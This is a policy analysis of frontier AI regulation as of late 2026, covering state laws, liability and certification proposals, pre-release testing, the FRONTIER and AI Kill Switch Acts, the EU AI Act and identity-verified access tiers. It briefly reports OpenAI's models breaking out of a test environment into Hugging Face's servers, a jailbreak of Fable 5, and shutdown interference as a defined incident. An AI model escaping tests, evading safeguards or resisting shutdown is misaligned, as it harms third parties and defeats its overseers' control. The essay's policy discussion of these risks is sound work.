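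Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Legislators made late changes to the bill that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers apparently injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

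SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. The protection covers dangers from any general-purpose model the developer works on, including those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Late in the process, legislators removed contractors from this protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

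The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

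The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) also imposes duties that California does not. A large frontier developer must file a statement of its ownership and contact details with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. It may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The company needs no approval, so this is a registration requirement, though the office can later require more reporting. The act exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and has no whistleblower section.

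On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from tying payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and the company publishes a redacted report. The dates in the table below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

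| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours (Senate version) |
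| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year (Senate version) |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only California's law was in force in early December 2026, so there is little experience of how well these duties work. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country. A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses the same 10^26 definition of a frontier model.

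The state laws adopt only part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. The revenue test singles out large companies, but the required framework covers only those companies' frontier models. If OpenAI released another model like o1-mini, trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the framework and the transparency report would not have to cover it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. A company could pass an Illinois audit by following its own framework exactly, even if that framework is weak.

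### Liability and private certification

The state laws do little for people harmed by AI systems. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general. A victim can still sue under ordinary tort law, but would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent. Supporters of stronger liability want developers to pay for more of the harm their models cause, which would give developers a financial reason to prevent it without a regulator prescribing how.

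The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published a model state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning they would pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill declares frontier development an "abnormally dangerous" activity, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that its AI model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims could bring class actions, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers. The institute justifies this in a companion bill on product liability, on the grounds that only developers have access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

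Ball accepts that developers should be liable for their own conduct. If a model escaped from OpenAI's test environment and defrauded people, OpenAI should probably be liable. But he opposes holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, because the network has so many uses that its operator cannot be responsible for all of them. Negligence also depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost any human wrongdoing is a foreseeable use of a machine that can reason. Lawyers would tend to sue the richest company involved. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He thinks a victim would find Anthropic the easiest to sue, however small its part in the harm.

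The telephone comparison is questionable because a developer can train a model, at least a closed one, to refuse to help with a crime, while a telephone company cannot do this with its network. Ball's point about open-weight models is stronger, because a court could always find that the developer would have had more control if it had kept the weights private. Negligence could then become strict liability in practice for anyone who published weights.

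Ball proposes a voluntary exchange instead. A legislature would create a commission to license several private certifiers, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose a certifier and be audited about once a year. In return, it would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by its customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A legislature could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

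Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. This penalty may be too severe to use. With only five to ten frontier developers in the country, one revocation might expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The proposal also depends on developers fearing those lawsuits. If courts rarely held them responsible for misuse, few would accept an audit in exchange for protection.

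California considered a certification bill of this kind, SB 813, in 2025, but it stalled. Fathom, an organisation that backed the bill and where Ball was a fellow, planned to introduce a revised version in 2026, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers on easier terms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer could avoid liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer could meet the bill's safety-protocol condition by agreeing to follow certain requirements under the EU's AI Act, according to the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly.

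ARI rejects this kind of exchange, arguing that compliance with federal rules should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour in court. It also says no healthy market of independent certifiers exists yet, so the government should examine developers itself and bring in private bodies only once they have shown they can do the work.

### Three companies and three triggers

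Three hypothetical companies show how the triggers differ. The first is a frontier laboratory that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $4 billion a year and spends $6 billion on AI research. The second is a start-up that distilled a small model with dangerous skill in biology, using 10^23 FLOP for training, a thousandth of the compute threshold. It earns $5 million and spends $20 million on research. The third is a retailer with $50 billion in revenue that buys its chatbots from the laboratory and builds no models of its own.

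| Company | Compute over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | AI research over $1 billion | State laws (compute and revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Retailer | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Revenue alone is a poor test because it measures a company's wealth regardless of what the company does. The states avoid covering the retailer by also requiring a frontier model. A test based on research spending also excludes the retailer, as long as the law defines AI research narrowly. If the retailer spent $1.2 billion on software to predict which products would sell, a loose definition might cover it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's would not.

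Compute and research-spending triggers give the same results for these three companies, but the results would differ if the laboratory changed its methods. Suppose it stops training huge models and relies on several smaller ones that reason for a long time, none above 8 × 10^25 FLOP, while its research budget stays at $6 billion. A compute trigger would no longer apply to its new models, but a spending trigger would still cover the company.

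A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded newcomer. A company could raise $3 billion from investors, spend most of it on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and sell nothing. Under the state laws it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would need no safety framework. ARI's blueprint would cover it, because ARI combines the 10^26 threshold with $100 million in annual spending on training. A revenue threshold also takes effect late. A frontier developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not become large under the state laws until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids most of this delay by counting planned spending, though a regulator would need to learn of the plans.

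The start-up meets none of the triggers in the table. New York's original act would not have covered it either. The act's definition of a frontier model included some distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but a large developer also had to have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models.

### Firms that split, move or stay small

A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in labour, banking and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. However, their sample wording does not add together the spending of related companies, so a statute would need a clause that does. The state laws already combine the revenue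 of all companies under common control, so a laboratory cannot reduce its total by moving sales to a sister company. They do not count the revenue of an investor that funds a laboratory without controlling it.

A developer could not easily escape state regulation by moving its headquarters. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company that moved to Texas would remain covered unless it stopped serving customers in New York, a large market. The act could also cover a foreign developer that published its model's weights and had no American offices or assets, but the attorney general might have no practical way to collect a fine.

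Small firms present a more serious problem, because an entity-based law is partly meant to exempt them. Ball estimated in 2025 that any expensive AI capability would cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after. Companies far below the threshold could then build it. California's legislature recognised this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

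Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules for the largest developers would still be needed, because new dangers are likely to appear first in their systems. Officials would learn about a dangerous capability before it became cheap, though they would still have to decide how to respond. If only a few smaller firms could build such models, a second entity-based law might cover them. If many could, governments might consider strict limits on using or even possessing powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. The measure they support most clearly is large-scale investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably using frontier models as part of the defence.

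## The case for testing or licensing each powerful model before release

The state laws on large developers let the company decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many researchers, some members of Congress and the head of Anthropic want an outside body to examine powerful models as well, and some want that body to be able to stop a release.

The proposals differ mainly in how much power an outside body would have. Registration gives it the least, and requiring a licence before release gives it the most. Mandatory testing requires the developer to have the model examined, but a bad result need not prevent its release. A power to block lets officials stop or withdraw a model they find too dangerous. If an understaffed regulator makes no decision for three months, the developer can release the model in the meantime under a power to block, but not under a licensing system.

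### From licences to tests, 2023 to 2025

Early proposals in the United States favoured licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework proposing a licensing system run by an independent body.

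In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) explain the reasoning behind a July 2023 white paper they wrote with a large group from universities, think tanks and industry. They argue that punishing misuse is not enough, because developers cannot reliably make a model refuse harmful requests and its abilities spread quickly. For example, an open-source model matched GPT-3 about two years after OpenAI released it. For the riskiest systems, they suggest a "safety case", in which the company has to convince a regulator that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. They put the burden of proof on companies rather than regulators because companies have far more technical expertise. They also propose a licence for releasing frontier models and possibly one for developing them.

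Hawley's next and milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would make developers of advanced AI systems take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and provide code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and publishing weights counts as a release. But the bill sets no passing mark, so a developer could legally release a model that had done badly in the tests. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements.

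State legislatures have also preferred milder rules. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compared state and foreign measures up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while bills close to existing industry practice had become law.

### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government power to block releases. Anthropic had until then supported transparency laws, because it was unclear what form the risks would take and a badly aimed law could create pointless work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview showed that the risks had arrived. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. In the United States,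 the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft before it can fly.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of those dangers. The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei adds that much more powerful systems might one day need rules closer to those for nuclear materials, though he does not propose such rules now.

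Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework would therefore cover two hypothetical companies that the state laws partly miss: the laboratory that switches to several models below 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the newcomer that spends billions before it sells anything.

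Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would examine their models and review the latest report. When developers release a more capable new model, they would publish its test results, but the framework does not clearly require the evaluator to finish before the release. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the developer had skipped a required step, a government agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests governments could begin with a lighter version.

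It also offers ways to limit the agency's power. Legislators could make the agency go to court for each penalty, or let it act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Under such limits, the Commerce Department could not have banned Fable 5 by private letter based on its own evaluation.

OpenAI's own blueprint, published eight days earlier, proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's answer sharply different, and notes that policymakers would still have to build most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including the institutions that would assess models. The companies split similarly in Massachusetts. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic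 endorsed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

In July, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated such a ban. He called instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, from any country. He argued that a ban on business use would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also said that testing should settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. He doubts that they help defenders more in biology, where a model might help someone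 turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years.

Requiring the same test for open and closed models could block some open-weight releases, even if the rules did not ban open-weight models as a category. Nobody can recall published weights, so a careful evaluator would need much stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release than before a closed one.

### Registration as a first step

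Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that leading scientists disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and that officials' knowledge depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. American law requires registration for cars, pesticides and securities offerings, but not for AI models.

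Hadfield's registry would require a developer to give the government confidential information about each frontier model, including the computing power and data used in training, the number of weights, the tests the developer has run and the risks it knows about. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard. When Hadfield and two co-authors first proposed this in July 2023, they set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it to mark the limit of what the government knew, without claiming that models became dangerous at that size.

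Commercial buyers would help enforce the rule. A company that bought access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, much as an employer must check that a new worker has permission to work. A foreign developer would have to register to sell to American businesses. The government could also suspend a registration. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could suspend the registrations of similar models. Customers' software might check a model's status with each request.

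A registry of this kind could therefore let officials block models, even though developers need no approval at the start. Much would depend on when the law allowed officials to suspend a registration. The duty to check applies to commercial buyers, so it is narrower than the ban on using unregistered models that Toner and Fist discuss. Hadfield does not say whether a business would have to check an open-weight model it downloads for internal use.

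### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would give federal officials emergency powers over models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It sorts developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

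| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Register every year, follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

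The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier, a private organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier cannot stop a release, but it must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill penalises a company that refuses an assessment or fails to respond to one. It lists no penalty for ignoring the verifier's recommended corrections, though later regulations could make them compulsory. This supports ARI's complaint in August that no proposal then on offer required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

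The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and it could ask for a hearing within the department. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional questions. The controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so a provisional order of that length could have ended before a judge considered it. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

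The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would keep them from improvising with other laws in some cases. They might still be able to use other grounds, such as the fear of foreign military use that Lutnick cited in June.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it leaves technical standards to specialists who can update them. But he identifies two weaknesses in its thresholds. A research company could spend more than $10 billion and still avoid the top tier because it had no revenue. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

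The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would remain in force. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises this provision and the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The bill was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

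### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July. It would require large providers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it or suspend particular accounts, but it would not require testing before release. It would cover providers that offer a model through a hosted service or similar mechanism and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. The bill would exempt anyone who operates or provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

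The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a provider to act after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The provider would have to tell users about the order where practicable. It could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer in five days. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. That is about 11% of daily revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year, as Anthropic reportedly was in August.

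*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to Commerce's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill's text does not clearly cover either case. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test, so the company could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack counted. In Anthropic's case, the government was concerned that someone might misuse Fable 5. A jailbreak is not in itself a covered incident, so the Secretary would have had no clear power to order a shutdown.

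### The European Union's duties for each model

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models without requiring a licence. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new model on the European market has had to write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

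The EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must test the model, including by having testers attack it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The provider can run the tests itself and does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

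The Act exempts developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from the requirements to prepare technical documentation and inform other businesses, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so the Act treats the most capable open and closed models largely alike, as Amodei wants.

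The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, or have the model withdrawn or recalled from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $65 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.95 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

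### Who would apply and what users would notice

| Scheme | Strength of the rule | Who must act | What an ordinary user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and Korinek's licence | Approval in advance | A handful of frontier developers | New models arrive later, or never |
| Hadfield's registry | Registration, with suspension | Developers, and businesses that buy from them | A product loses its model after a suspension |
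| Hawley's 2025 bill | Testing without a passing mark | Anyone releasing an advanced AI system | Possibly a later release |
| Anthropic's framework | Testing, with options to block | Developers above the compute and money thresholds | Public risk reports, and occasionally a withdrawn model |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration, audits and emergency orders | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | A sudden suspension in an emergency |
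| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders only | Large commercial providers | A notice and loss of service |
| EU AI Act | Notification, testing and a power to withdraw | Providers of general-purpose models | A later European release, or a withdrawal |

Only a licence would require a developer to apply for approval of each model. The other schemes require the developer to file information, submit to examination or obey an order. None of them would make an ordinary chatbot user register or apply for anything.

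Individual customers could still lose access. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary identify an account, user or pattern of use for suspension as part of an emergency order. The company could appeal against the order, but the bill gives the user no appeal. An order under the FRONTIER Act could also restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", which might let the government exclude one group of customers while others kept access.

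### Would the largest firms capture the regulator?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can easily follow but start-ups and open-source developers cannot. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the dispute became heated in August. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize".

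Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the measures it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is of limited use. Anderljung and Korinek accept that their proposal could concentrate the market, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers and stronger use of antitrust law.

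The thresholds partly address the charge. A start-up that spends $20 million a year on research would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, so compliance costs could not keep it out of the market. The industry has also shown some resistance. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act drew complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

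The question of who would control the standards remains, even with exemptions. The people who know most about frontier models work for their developers, and under the FRONTIER Act a very large developer would choose its own verifier. King expects verifiers to compete on quality, but he notes that developers will avoid those that are slow or expensive, which could reward leniency. The bill would let Commerce revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but it would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Anthropic suggests pooling the funding for evaluators and assigning them at random, which would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly one. ARI wants the government to set the standards and do the first examinations.

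Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint than other small firms. Axios notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. If evaluators required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, no open-weight model could pass, even if the paperwork were light. Such a rule would help Anthropic and OpenAI even if they supported it for honest reasons.

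### Delay and unreliable tests

Sacks also predicts that "long queues" of models waiting for approval would handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content. That does not show that China would delay releasing its frontier models.

The risk of a backlog depends on the scheme. A licensing agency that fell behind would hold up every new model. But the FRONTIER Act lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the ordinary process need not delay the release. Anthropic's framework requires new published results only when a model is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. The public waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6, but that was a single model, so the wait is weak evidence of how an agency would cope with dozens.

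A harder problem is that tests can miss dangerous abilities. According to Anderljung and Korinek, researchers had access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to think step by step improved its answers. A regulator that tested the model on its first day would have underestimated it. Tests of safeguards can also miss weaknesses, since outside experts attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours before the reported jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

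Supporters answer that evaluators should keep testing after release and that the government should be able to reverse its decision. This is a good reply for closed models, but for open-weight models the first decision is effectively final, so supporters have to accept either releasing some dangerous models or rejecting some harmless ones.

### Developers outside the country

A national rule also has limited force over foreign developers. Anthropic acknowledged in its July statement that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales and on large-scale distillation, which would slow the training of models beyond the reach of American law.

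Hadfield proposes regulating access to the market. A Chinese company that wants American business customers would have to register its model, and the EU can fine a foreign provider or exclude it from the European market. These measures give commercial developers a reason to comply, but they do much less to stop a person who intends to cause harm, because that person would not check a registry before downloading a model. Amodei objects to banning Chinese models for American businesses because the companies that obey the rule are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack, and the same objection applies here.

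## The case for identifying and monitoring who uses powerful AI

Testing a model before release shows its capabilities, but not how a particular customer will use it. The largest AI companies have therefore begun to give everyone a model with strict safeguards, relax those safeguards for people who have verified their identity, and monitor both groups for misuse. The US government has taken a similar approach to computing power by requiring chip sellers to find out who will use their chips.

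A provider might want to know more about its users because attackers and defenders can ask for the same help with hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may intend to repair the code, or to attack others who run the same software. A provider that knows nothing about its users has to treat attackers and defenders alike, so strict safeguards obstruct defenders and loose ones help attackers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that stronger evidence about a user should bring wider access.

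### How providers grade access

OpenAI started its trusted-access programme as a pilot in February 2026 and began extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. By May it had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for a program to exploit the flaw, the model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected software. It wrote the program for a verified defender but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only selected defenders could use, built the attack and used it to break into a test server.

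OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled. Most of its ability is therefore already in the publicly available GPT-5.5, behind safeguards, and a person who found a good jailbreak could use that ability without showing identification.

Anthropic reorganised its own programme in October 2026, and its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. The tiers are for work that Claude's safeguards would otherwise block, including red teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ordinary customers can still use Claude to review code and fix known problems.

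| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

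Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access must pass an identity check and describe their security work. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it registered as a business at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent contract, test report or client reference. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on a customer's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to use the model for its clients.

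### From a passport to a closed account

An identity check usually involves a physical document and a live photograph. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may ask for a selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but does not keep its own copy. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company may require government identification and makes no exceptions.

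The check establishes who opened an account, but a thief or a buyer might use it later. Since 1 September 2026, individuals in OpenAI's programme have therefore had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret key stored on a physical device. Members without one return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that let a customer's software reach the model, at least every seven days.

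Providers then keep records and search them for misuse. OpenAI monitors for cyberattacks with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by how suspicious they look. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict arrangements under which they keep no record of a customer's requests. Anthropic's programme requires data retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption for their internal use of its most advanced models.

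Resellers make monitoring harder because the developer may not know who a reseller's customers are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has required services that connect users directly to its models to get its approval and investigate suspected violations. Anthropic does not yet let members of its cyber programme build products that let their own customers prompt the model.

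When a provider finds misuse, it can block the request, ask for identification or close the account. Closing an account achieves little if the customer can open another with a new email address, so an identity check makes closure more effective. OpenAI introduced such a check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to build on its advanced models. Each identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*.

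A provider can also report misuse to the authorities. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but does not require them to search for it. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a customer's suspicious request does not count as one. In June, Anthropic went further than these laws require by promising the Commerce Department that it would report malicious activity.

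### What companies choose and what the law requires

None of the state, federal or European measures on frontier models described so far requires a developer to check its users' identities. Companies set the trusted-access tiers, the rules on bans and most of the periods for keeping logs, and can change them without legislative approval. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to withdraw access to its cyber programme "at any time in our sole discretion".

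Laws to protect children come closest to a general duty to check users. *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists European rules on age checks, British fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and age-verification duties in more than 25 US states among the pressures on AI companies. An age check can reveal much less than an identity check. OpenAI uses a program to estimate from a user's behaviour whether they are a minor. Adults misjudged as minors can submit a document and a selfie, and OpenAI learns only that they are adults. Anthropic's rule is stricter because Claude is only for adults. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the user passes a check.

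Since June, the line between what AI companies choose to do and what they are required to do has become less clear. The government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, although no published rule requires this. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity in order to end a ban, so the promise is hard to call voluntary, but no legislature voted for it and no court has reviewed it.

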